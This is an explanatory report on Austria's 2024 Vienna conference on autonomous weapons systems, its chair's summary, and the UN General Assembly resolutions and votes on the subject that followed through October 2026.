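# Austria's 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons and What Followed

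## Why did Austria call the conference, and what happened there?

On 29 and 30 April 2024, the Austrian foreign ministry hosted a conference in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads: Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Challenge of Regulation". More than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states, which by Austria's account made it the largest gathering on the subject so far. The hosts wanted to build political pressure for a treaty, not to negotiate one in Vienna. Diplomats in Geneva had discussed a treaty for ten years without starting negotiations. The only document the conference produced was a non-binding summary by the chair. Whether to move from talks to negotiations was a question for the Geneva process's review conference, due in November 2026.

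### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Austria used similar wording in the views it sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2024.

The loitering drone is one of the weapon types listed in Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*. A crew loads the drone with a target profile, such as the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle, and launches it over a stretch of front. The drone circles, compares its sensor readings with the profile, and dives when it finds a match. The crew chose the profile, the area and the moment of launch, but they did not choose the vehicle and could not have known which one the drone would hit, or when. If an operator watches the video feed and picks the vehicle, the same drone is not an autonomous weapon.

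Software that only suggests targets to a person falls outside the definition too. The best-known case was in the news just before the conference. The Tel Aviv magazine +972 had reported that Israel was using a program called Lavender to suggest people to kill in Gaza, a story Israel disputed (Tirone, 2024, *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes*). With such a program, a person still decides whether to strike, perhaps in a hurry and with little thought, and a separate weapon carries out the attack. Campaigners worry about both technologies for similar reasons, and journalists often didn't distinguish between them; the Scientific American piece moves from autonomous drones in Ukraine to Lavender in a single sentence. The British disarmament group Article 36 was more careful. In its *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*, it called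 the Gaza programs "target suggestion systems" and cited them as a reason to regulate autonomous weapons now.

It is hard to say how widely autonomous weapons were already used in 2024. Some have existed for years, as Human Rights Watch noted in *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024), but armies had limited where and for how long they operated. *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons*, an agency report in Dawn, described most of the newer ones as ideas or prototypes, but noted that the drones used by both sides in Ukraine were growing more independent. UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Austria wants to drop "lethal" because the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death.

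### Ten years in Geneva

Until 2023, states discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The CCW had 126 parties at the time of the Vienna conference. They took up autonomous weapons in 2014 and in 2016 set up an expert group, the Group of Governmental Experts, to continue the work.

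The group's main achievement was endorsing 11 guiding principles in 2019. These affirm that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans must keep control of and responsibility for them. At a webinar summarised in VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024), the German researcher Anja Dahlmann saw little progress towards binding rules since then and little reason to expect more.

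Most diplomats and campaigners who wanted a treaty blamed the consensus rule. In the CCW a decision passes only if no party objects, so one government can stop a proposal that all the others support. *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) lists Russia and the United States among the countries that had blocked binding restrictions.

Russia and the United States gave different reasons for opposing treaty negotiations in New York in November 2023, as recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023). Russia rejected any binding instrument or moratorium on principle. Its delegate argued that existing law fully covers these weapons and that they can make fewer errors than human operators. The United States took a softer position, saying the time was "not right" for negotiations because states first had to clarify how existing law applies.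 It had submitted draft articles in Geneva with six allies for that purpose.

This largely explains why the expert group could agree on principles but not on a protocol. The principles mostly restated law that Russia and the United States already accepted. A protocol would have added new obligations, and under the consensus rule either country could block them, however many other states wanted them.

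### Austria's route to Vienna

Austria first tried working through the expert group. In September 2021 it held an online conference on human control over autonomous weapons, and Acheson and Pytlak (2021), in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons*, described its purpose as contributing to the group's work in Geneva. In October 2022 Austria turned to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and no state has a veto, and delivered a joint statement on behalf of 70 states.

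In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Alexander Kmentt (2026), who ran the Austrian foreign ministry's disarmament department and organised the Vienna conference, explained why Austria called it. He pointed out that many states do not belong to the CCW and others cannot afford to follow its meetings, yet cheap autonomous weapons will reach all of them. He also thought the expert group focused too narrowly on the law of war and left out human rights law, the spread of the weapons to armed groups, and the risk of accidental escalation.

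Meanwhile, other governments organised regional meetings. Costa Rica held the first in February 2023, and 33 Latin American and Caribbean states signed its communiqué. Luxembourg held one in April and Trinidad and Tobago in September, followed by the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Most of these meetings ended with a call for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty.

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), added a deadline to the call for a treaty. They jointly urged states to open negotiations on a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, and to finish by 2026. Austria adopted this deadline.

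The resolution that Austria and ten partner states from several regions put to the UN General Assembly that autumn was much more cautious. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) does not mention a treaty or 2026. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, and of outside bodies such as the ICRC, civil society groups and industry, and to report back the following year, and it put the subject on the agenda for that session. The Assembly described the problem as one to address "in particular" through the expert group in Geneva, and acknowledged in the preamble that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

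That caution won the votes of many states that did not want a treaty. The First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament, approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and the United Kingdom voted in favour, though the American delegate said Washington would not support "a parallel process" to the CCW. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China abstained, along with Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

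The committee also voted on individual paragraphs, and those votes give a better idea of what troubled Russia. Russia abstained on the request for a report, but voted against inviting outside bodies to contribute and against putting the subject on the next year's agenda. These votes fit its delegate's complaint that the sponsors intended to move the whole discussion out of the expert group.

On 22 December the full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Votes in favour fell from 164 in the committee to 152, mostly because of absences. According to the UN General Assembly's voting record, ten fewer states voted in December, and only Madagascar and South Sudan moved from yes to abstention. Niger, which had voted no in the committee, abstained.

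The resolution gave the Vienna conference a practical purpose. Kmentt told Klare (2024), in *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, that the agenda was meant to provide expert material for the Secretary-General's report and to encourage states to submit their views. Austria also had the wider motive that had led it to take the issue to New York. At the VCDNP webinar, two weeks before the conference, Kmentt said the issue needed a broader discussion than the expert group's terms allowed, with more states and more of civil society taking part. He also said beforehand that the conference would have no negotiated outcome. On 17 April, the day after the webinar, the Austrian parliament passed an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a binding treaty.

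By then Austria had a competitor in the United States. In March the US State Department had brought about 150 people to the University of Maryland, from nearly all of the 52 countries that had signed its declaration on military AI. The declaration's commitments are purely voluntary.

### Two days in the Hofburg

The conference met in the Hofburg, the former imperial palace. In his opening speech, foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg said, "This is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation", the line that most newspapers used. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and after the war he argued for international control of nuclear arms. Weiss's *At the Crossroads* quotes the longest passage of the speech in print. Before the Oppenheimer line, Schallenberg said that autonomous weapons would "soon fill the world's battlefields", that AI-enabled drones and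 AI-based target selection were already there, and that technology was racing ahead of politics. He asked how states could avoid handing decisions over life and death to machines, deal with algorithms "prone to mistakes and bias", head off an arms race and keep the weapons from terrorists. After the line, he called for international rules "to ensure human control". Klare reports that he also warned that the "preventative window" for such action was closing.

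The historical comparison is slightly inexact, because Oppenheimer made his appeals after Hiroshima, when it was too late to prevent the weapon, whereas Schallenberg wanted rules beforehand. Kmentt told Weiss that the similarity was in the warnings, since leading AI experts were now asking for rules, as Oppenheimer, Einstein and others had pressed for regulation of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He added that the present state of world politics made agreement very difficult. Andreas Bilgeri, a disarmament expert at Austria's mission in Geneva, emphasized timing. Writing in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he conceded that such weapons "or at least their preliminary stages" already existed, but argued that states could still agree on rules before the technology spread. If they waited, he warned, the most advanced militaries would set the rules through their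 own practice.

Bilgeri said this was "indeed" the Oppenheimer moment of this generation. In its formal submission to the Secretary-General, written after the conference, Austria said only that this "could be" such a moment.

Kmentt also sounded less sure of the remedy. "A classical approach to arms control doesn't work," he told Tirone during the conference, because autonomous weapons combine technologies that have civilian uses and are not a single weapons system. Tirone took this to mean that states might have to get by with export controls and existing law. Kmentt told Weiss that a treaty was the goal and that moving from discussion to negotiation was the hard part. The two remarks are compatible, but they suggest that the conference's architect did not expect a quick treaty.

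The keynote speaker was Jaan Tallinn, who helped set up Skype and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He spoke mainly about weapons that target people. In the core of his argument, as quoted by DailyAI, he said that AI systems make selection errors, such as a camera system that mistook a referee's bald head for the football and self-driving cars that killed pedestrians they had failed to recognise. Such errors in a weapon, he warned, could start a war. He argued that better accuracy would not solve the problem, because a weapon that could tell people apart perfectly would make it "significantly easier to carry out genocides" and killings aimed at people with particular characteristics. This is a reply to a common defence of autonomous weapons, that they will make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

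Spoljaric (2024) made a legal argument in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*. She said autonomous weapons "fire themselves" based on data from their sensors. The law of war requires an attacker to judge beforehand whether an attack will do excessive harm to civilians, and she asked how anyone could do that without knowing what the weapon would strike, where or when. She wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict, with restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. She also cautioned that reports of autonomous weapons in current wars were hard to verify.

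The foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone also spoke, and the Holy See delivered a message from Pope Francis. Arnoldo André Tinoco of Costa Rica worried that the weapons were becoming easy to make. He said a student with a 3-D printer and some programming could now build a dangerous drone. Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, listed three obstacles to a treaty: the major military powers lacked the will to engage, they did not trust one another, and states had not agreed on definitions.

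Four expert panels filled the rest of the programme:

- The first took up the technology and the future of armed conflict, including how autonomous weapons relate to other military uses of AI.
- The second dealt with human control and accountability under the law, and with how far moral and legal judgements before an attack need a human being to make them.
- Human dignity was the subject of the third: what it means to process people as sensor data and then use force on them, and what biased data does to that process.
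- The last panel ranged more widely, over lessons from civilian AI and the danger that autonomous weapons would set off an arms race, make it easier to start a war and reach terrorist groups.

Austrian diplomats co-moderated three of the panels with colleagues from Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Costa Rica, which had all hosted earlier regional conferences.

The floor was open for statements on the second afternoon. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists more than fifty national delegations as speakers, including the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom. Making a statement did not commit a government to anything, but Russia spoke even though it had told the First Committee six months earlier that taking the subject to any forum other than the expert group would be counterproductive. India, which had voted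 against the resolution, and Israel, which had abstained, are not on the list. Kmentt spoke last and read out the chair's summary, which Austria then sent to the Secretary-General for his report.

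## What did the chair's summary say, and how was it judged?

The summary takes up a little over two pages in the annex where the UN General Assembly later published it. Austria wrote it more as an argument for a treaty than as a record of the meeting. It attributed no view to any delegation, so readers cannot learn from it that some governments at the conference opposed new binding rules.

Klare attributed the summary to Schallenberg, but Bilgeri's account in Ethik und Militär and Reaching Critical Will's speaker list both point to Kmentt.

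### What Austria wrote

Most of the summary describes dangers. Austria warned that weapons built for speed "may not allow for meaningful human control", that armed groups could acquire them, that machines reacting to one another could escalate a conflict, and that governments might use force more readily.

The legal reasoning is that the law of war addresses people, so people have to answer for an attack. To judge whether an attack is lawful, they must understand the weapon, where they mean to use it and the likely result. If nobody can understand a weapon well enough, or confine it to a particular setting, nobody controls it, and Austria concluded that its use would not be compatible with the law. Austria drew this argument from the expert panels, whose discussions it summarized in sixteen points.

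The summary's main political claim was that there is "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach. Under this approach, states would explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law or are ethically unacceptable, and regulate all others.

States did converge, but mostly on the structure of a future agreement. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) covers 58 submissions from states and groups of states, 47 of which supported some form of prohibition or regulation. Even the United States used the two-tier label for the draft articles it had submitted in Geneva with its allies, but those articles would ban only weapons that existing law already forbids. Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) reports that nobody at the expert group's 2024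 sessions disputed a ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Most states, though not Russia, would also have banned weapons whose effects nobody can reasonably anticipate or control. States were divided on most other points.

The phrase "ethically unacceptable" in the chair's summary went further than what governments had converged on. When the UN Secretariat summarised governments' views that summer, it defined the two-tier approach as banning weapons that cannot comply with international law and regulating the rest, with no mention of ethics.

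In the summary, Austria called targeting people "a most pressing ethical issue". Article 36's *Vienna Conference* slightly misquotes this as "the most pressing ethical issue", which makes the claim stronger. Austria also wrote that weapons that distinguish between groups of people would be prone to biases in their data, which can harm already marginalised people most. The summary did not propose a ban on weapons that target people, although Spoljaric had asked the conference to do so.

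In the summary's last sentence, Austria affirmed "our strong commitment to work with urgency" for "an international legal instrument" on autonomous weapons. Austria set no deadline of its own, though it had cited the call by Guterres and Spoljaric to finish by 2026. It also named no forum, so a government could endorse the sentence whether it wanted a new CCW protocol or a treaty negotiated in New York.

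### Who put their names to it

The summary is not binding, and governments did not negotiate its text. Austria stated that the points were "exclusively" the chair's and did not prejudice any government's position. Austria had used the same format for its conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, presenting that summary "in a purely national capacity" (Pressenza, 2022). The format lets the host avoid a dispute over wording, but the summary's influence then depends on which governments endorse it afterwards.

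Austria invited states to associate themselves with the summary. By late May 2024, 20 had done so, counting Austria itself. A commentary published that summer, *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, put the number at 30 three months after the conference. Automated Decision Research counted 32 in August, less than a quarter of the 144 states that attended.

The May list contains no permanent member of the Security Council. More surprisingly, it lacks six of the ten governments that had put forward the 2023 resolution with Austria: Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Switzerland. Costa Rica is the only one of the five regional conference hosts on the list.

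This is weak evidence of opposition, however, because governments had less than four weeks between the conference and the UN's deadline, and some preferred their own texts. The Philippines and Sierra Leone, for example, joined a separate group submission. Of the 58 submissions, 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument, although that count includes group texts and the chair's summary.

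Attendance is no better as evidence of support. In *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*, Stop Killer Robots cited the wide participation as proof of a "growing consensus" for binding rules, but Russia and the United States also took part.

A pledge open to states and national Red Cross societies at the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent reuses wording from the last sentence of Austria's summary. It commits signatories to work "with urgency and with all interested stakeholders" for an international legal instrument. Unlike that sentence, the pledge also sets out both tiers, and it calls for a ban on weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control.

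### Two prohibitions and three conditions

Austria had left the content of the two tiers vague in the summary, but its submission to the Secretary-General was more exact and proposed two prohibitions. States would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control. They would also ban those that select and attack people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person" and offends the principles of humanity or the public conscience.

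All other autonomous weapons would be legal as long as people kept meaningful human control over them. Austria named three conditions for this:

- The people using the weapon understand how it functions.
- They have adequately assessed the setting in which they will use it.
- In light of both, they limit how long it operates, over what area, how many attacks it makes and against what types of target.

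Together these should let an operator foresee an attack's effects and judge them legally and morally. Austria also wanted users to review the weapon whenever its functioning changes, which matters for software that learns.

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition to destroy air-defence radars. The munition homes in on the signal of one military radar type, is confined to a block of empty desert, can strike only once and shuts down after two hours. The crew knows what the sensor responds to and has checked that no civilian radar in the area gives off a similar signal. The crew does not know which radar the munition will hit, but any radar it could hit is a lawful target. This weapon would pass. The strike may kill the radar's operators, but the munition does not target them as people.

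If the crew released the same munition for two days over a port, where ships and an airport use similar radars, they could no longer foresee the result. This use would break the rules on control in Austria's scheme, though the munition itself would presumably stay legal.

The drone could instead have a human profile and attack any adult carrying a long object. A shepherd with a staff may fit that profile, and so may a soldier trying to surrender. The crew cannot predict whom the drone will kill, so it falls under the ban on unpredictable weapons. The ban on targeting people is based on dignity, not error rates, so the drone's maker could not avoid it by arguing that better sensors will solve the problem.

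The scope of that ban is unclear. "In a manner that violates the dignity" could cover every autonomous attack on a person or only some of them. A drone that selects people by ethnicity would be illegal on either reading, while one that recognises enemy uniforms on an open battlefield would be illegal only on the broad one. The ICRC wants the broad ban, but only 12 of the 58 submissions mentioned a need to prohibit weapons that target people. Palayer and Bruun report that in the expert group, New Zealand, Pakistan and Palestine wanted to confine autonomous weapons to targeting objects, while Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed a categorical limit, arguing that legality depends on the context.

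Meaningful human control is also disputed, although 36 submissions supported some standard of human control. Australia objected that the law of war does not expressly require such control. The United Kingdom used the phrase "meaningful human control" in its submission, but tied it to whatever level of human involvement satisfies existing law and British policy.

The United States avoids the term altogether. In its reply, which the UN General Assembly published in the same annex as the summary, it argued that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the difficulties, and that the aim should be for weapons to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It pointed to the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems and to missiles that find their target after launch. It said that armed forces have for decades used weapons that select their own targets without legal controversy,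 and that the added precision can reduce the risk to civilians. As the technology improves, it expects an autonomous function to be a better choice than manual control in more situations.

The main question is whether human control is valuable in itself or only as a means to lawful attacks. If it is only a means, a sufficiently good machine can replace it. Austria instead links control to accountability, because a person who could not foresee what a weapon would do cannot properly answer for it, however well the weapon performs on average. The American reply addresses this only in part. The United States wants measures to ensure accountability but does not accept that they require a fixed level of human involvement.

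### How observers judged the conference

Klare, writing in *Arms Control Today*, found strong support for regulating autonomous weapons but reported, citing the organisers, that the conference had not settled exactly how to do it. He saw "near-universal agreement" that using such weapons without persistent human control is incompatible with law and morality. That seems too generous, given what the United States wrote to the UN within a month.

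He also divided governments into two groups. He wrote that most of those represented appeared to favour abandoning the CCW for a treaty, preferably through the General Assembly. He listed among them Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States still considered the CCW the most appropriate forum.

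The second list is more accurate than the first. Switzerland told the Secretary-General that no other multilateral forum seemed better placed than the CCW. Chile supported a binding instrument, but wanted it as an additional CCW protocol. Brazil supported continued talks in the expert group, but also asked states to explore every other avenue. Klare seems to have treated support for a treaty as support for leaving Geneva, but many governments wanted a treaty without moving the talks. Of the 58 submissions, 35 backed a binding instrument and 27 called the CCW the preferable or appropriate forum, so at least four did both.

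Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, a research intern at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), was more critical. VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024) summarises the commentary he wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He saw the conference as an effort to push states to break with the existing talks, which were too slow for those who wanted a strict treaty. He warned that states going ahead without the more hesitant governments could fatally damage those talks and end up with a treaty that had little practical effect.

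Austria's texts support only part of this reading. Austria wanted more than the CCW could offer, and it kept the summary open to any forum. But in the summary it described the expert group's discussions as "ongoing and valuable". Two years later Kmentt still hoped that the group's draft would become the basis for negotiations and that the CCW's Review Conference would decide on them. He said that "one single forum is not enough", which is an argument for adding talks in New York to those in Geneva. That still may not have reassured a government that feared losing its veto.

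Campaign groups were pleased with the conference but impatient for negotiations. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said support for negotiations was "reaching unprecedented levels". The group Article 36 counted more than 110 states that had spoken in favour of a binding instrument, but said Vienna had to be a starting point and states now had to negotiate. *AI and autonomous weapons systems* (Linney and Tang, 2024), written for the peacebuilding organisation Saferworld, described the remaining challenge as giving high-level commitments legal force.

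### Geneva or a treaty without the major powers

The first argument for moving the talks out of Geneva is that states there have a veto. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told the conference that the CCW was "a dead end" because states like Russia could block any meaningful measure. He wanted the General Assembly to negotiate a treaty. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 asked in Vienna for a forum in which a "highly militarised minority" could not stop the rest. In a 2025 paper for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, she predicted that the CCW would never agree on a mandate to negotiate.

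States have bypassed consensus bodies before. In 1996 CCW parties agreed to restrict anti-personnel landmines but not to ban them, so a group of states led by Canada negotiated a ban among themselves and signed it in 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. The General Assembly convened the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Kmentt was one of that treaty's architects.

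The sceptics' best evidence is that the United States, Russia and China have joined none of these three treaties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states also gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, because they feared Russia, which had never joined it.

Against this, Spoljaric told the conference that the treaties on mines and chemical weapons save lives even though some states never ratified them, according to Computer Weekly. The mine treaty is a fair example, but the chemical weapons treaty better supports the other side, because diplomats negotiated it by consensus in Geneva and the United States, Russia and China all joined it. China's submission offered another agreement reached by consensus, the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons, as a model for banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

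The value of a treaty without the largest producers depends largely on who will use autonomous weapons. If Kmentt is right that they will be cheap and spread widely, they resemble landmines more than nuclear weapons, and such a treaty could restrain many future buyers. It would do little to reduce the danger of an arms race between the largest producers, which Austria had also given as a reason to act.

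The United States warned the Secretary-General that efforts that exclude interested states or do not work by consensus could lead to "fragmentation and divergent approaches". Hoppenbrouwers wanted to avoid that outcome by combining a lenient binding treaty that hesitant governments could accept with stricter voluntary measures. He admitted that this would be very hard to achieve and might still fail. He wrote that diplomacy means "engaging productively with states that are willing to inflict this harm". His plan might win over the American government, which objected mainly to the timing, but Russia could veto a lenient treaty in the CCW as easily as a strict one.

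The United States and the United Kingdom preferred voluntary rules. In February 2023 the United States had launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its premise, according to Klare, is that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses if armed forces obey international law and keep the weapons within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The American government called the declaration "complementary" to the expert group's work, and Austria agreed in its submission that the process was valuable. Bilgeri thought it added a practical side to the debate, but he doubted that soft law could stop states from "pushing the boundaries further". Goose was harsher, saying that codes of conduct and political declarations "only pave the way for a future of ...".

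The declaration had the support of the United States, the world's strongest military power, and a treaty negotiated against American wishes would lack that support. But neither Russia nor China had signed the declaration by the time of the Vienna conference.

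## What did the UN General Assembly do next?

The General Assembly returned to autonomous weapons every autumn after the Vienna conference, but it did not open treaty negotiations of its own. In 2024 it called two days of talks in New York, and in 2025 it asked the parties to the CCW to finish a draft in Geneva. In October 2026 its First Committee asked the parties to start negotiating. Around 160 states voted for each of these texts. The United States supported the first and opposed the other two.

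### The Secretary-General's report

Austria's summary of the conference reached the UN in time for the report that the Assembly had requested in resolution 78/241. The report, dated 1 July 2024, has 179 pages, about 160 of which reproduce the replies. In the rest, the UN Secretariat summarised what governments had written, and Guterres added his own conclusions.

In this document, published by the UN General Assembly, the Secretariat did not say which government held which view. It wrote "many States", "several States" or "the view was expressed", which gives a rough idea of numbers. "Many States" considered the expert group the appropriate forum. The idea that the Assembly could start treaty negotiations itself appears only as a view that someone expressed.

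The Secretariat's summary mentions the Vienna conference in half a sentence, at the end of a passage on regional and international meetings that states had brought up. It lists several of the same dangers as Austria's summary, such as machines escalating a conflict by reacting to one another and biased data harming marginalised groups. But governments wrote about these dangers in their own replies, so it is hard to tell what came from Vienna. It is also hard to tell whether the conference affected the number of replies, because the UN had asked every member state for one in February. The annex includes one reply from the ICRC and 28 from civil society, but has no section for industry.

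Guterres went further in his conclusions than most governments had in their replies. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* quotes him on the "widespread concern" that these weapons could erode existing law and the "strong sense that time is running out". He repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. He also described the autonomous targeting of people as "a moral line that must not be crossed". Stop Killer Robots welcomed the phrase, although few governments had asked for a ban on such targeting. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned* reports that he encouraged the Assembly to take up the subject in parallel with existing talks because it is the most inclusive UN body. Governments disagreed on both points, so his conclusions are better evidence of his own position than of agreement among states.

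Austria had also wanted the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation, to address autonomous weapons. World leaders adopted the Pact at a summit in New York on 22 September 2024. It included only a commitment to advance discussions on the subject "with urgency", as Stop Killer Robots' *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots* (2024) reported. That fell well short of the treaty by 2026 that Guterres had asked for.

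### Resolution 79/62 and the New York talks

On 2 December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It decided to hold "open informal consultations" on the Secretary-General's report in New York in 2025, and called on the expert group to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025", a year early. In the preamble it acknowledged the Vienna conference, the latest regional meetings and a summit on military AI in South Korea.

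Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. The United States voted in favour, as it had in 2023, and China abstained again. India, which had voted against in 2023, abstained. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also abstained, though none of them had in 2023. They may have objected more to the New York forum than to the subject, since only Poland among them abstained again when the next resolution kept the work in Geneva.

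States that opposed talks outside the CCW had already influenced the text. *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (Minor, 2024) says the consultations lasted only two days because of "a concerted push" by these states. The Assembly also required the talks to support the expert group's work, which made them difficult to use as a rival process.

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. According to *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS* (Acheson, 2025), at least 96 states took an active part. Some of them were outside the CCW, including Egypt, which signed the convention but never ratified it, and Iran, which never signed. The expert group's chair, a Dutch ambassador, briefed the meeting and invited states outside the CCW to attend the group as observers "or even better" to join the convention (Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

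The programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. Human rights was the main addition to what the Geneva talks covered. The expert group deals mostly with the law of war, under which soldiers may attack enemy fighters simply for being enemy fighters. Human rights law is stricter and also applies in peacetime, when police may generally kill only to protect life from an immediate threat. An autonomous drone guarding a border would therefore raise questions that a treaty based on the law of war might leave open. Austria asked the other delegations which human rights concerns would remain if the CCW agreed on a treaty with both tiers.

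Austria also raised several practical problems:

- Are export controls enough to keep the weapons from armed groups and criminals, or do states have to set limits when the weapons are developed?
- If a weapon learns, how much can it change before it needs a new legal review, and how much learning should be allowed while it is in use?
- How can rules prevent "nominal human input", where an operator approves whatever the machine proposes?

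The last of these matters for the definition of an autonomous weapon, because an armed force could add a button that the operator always presses and then argue that a person chose the target.

Participants also disagreed about biased data. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research suggested larger and more inclusive datasets. Acheson, who writes for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, objected that this would give armies and police still more data about people who had not consented.

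Austria briefed delegations on the Vienna conference at the final session. By then 40 states had associated themselves with the chair's summary, up from 32 in August 2024.

### Why no negotiations followed

The meeting could not open negotiations, because the Assembly had called it only to discuss a report. But the Assembly could have ordered negotiations that autumn by majority vote, as it had for the nuclear ban treaty, and Amnesty International urged it to do so.

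One reason it didn't was opposition to a second forum. Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States objected to a "parallel" process. Australia's objection was more awkward for Austria, because Australia had voted for the resolution that set up the consultations. Speaking for 21 states, Australia told the meeting that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". It had evidently supported two days of talks in New York without wanting to move work on the treaty there.

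The other reason is that Austria did not ask for negotiations in its next draft. In April 2026 Kmentt explained that the Assembly's resolutions helped "democratize" the discussion beyond the CCW's members and had also "formulated clear expectations" of the expert group. On this account, Austria was using the Assembly to put pressure on the CCW. This approach probably also kept the support of more governments than a resolution launching negotiations would have, but it left the decision with a body in which any party could block it.

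Schallenberg had left the foreign ministry by the time of the May talks, and career diplomats have since led Austria's effort in public. Kmentt, who had organised the Vienna conference, became Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, where the CCW meets. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* summarises a public forum where another ambassador, Gregor Schusterschitz, argued for binding rules by 2026. Caroline Wörgötter introduced the next draft resolution in New York in October 2025 on behalf of Austria and 21 other states.

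### The United States changes its vote

The Assembly adopted that draft on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It called on CCW parties to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", with a view to future negotiations. The elements are draft provisions that could later become a treaty or another agreement. The Assembly planned no further consultations of its own and only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges".

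The text was more cautious than the 2024 one in several places. In 2024 the Assembly had noted Guterres's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a treaty, but this time it noted his calls to "commence" them. It also added his remark that the work in Geneva was moving in the right direction, and dropped the reference to Vienna and a passage reaffirming its own role in international peace and security.

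The United States voted against it anyway, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The change of administration in January 2025 seems a better explanation than the wording, since this resolution called for less in New York than the one the United States had supported a year earlier. In autumn 2025 the United States also switched from yes to no on a broader resolution about military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

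Different numbers of states turn up for committee votes and for votes of the full Assembly, so the table covers only the full Assembly.

| Full Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (78/241) | 152 | 4 | 11 | for | against | abstained | against |
| December 2024 (79/62) | 166 | 3 | 15 | for | against | abstained | abstained |
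| December 2025 (80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 | against | against | abstained | for, or did not vote |

### What the votes prove

The First Committee went further on 29 October 2026, voting 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to ask CCW parties to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. India, one of the five opponents in the committee's 2023 vote, did not vote against this text, and neither did China.

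Support in the committee had barely changed since 2023, with 164 votes in favour that year, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. But the committee's request had become much stronger, from a report in 2023 to negotiations in 2026. Keeping almost the same number of votes for the stronger request was some progress, even though the United States had changed sides.

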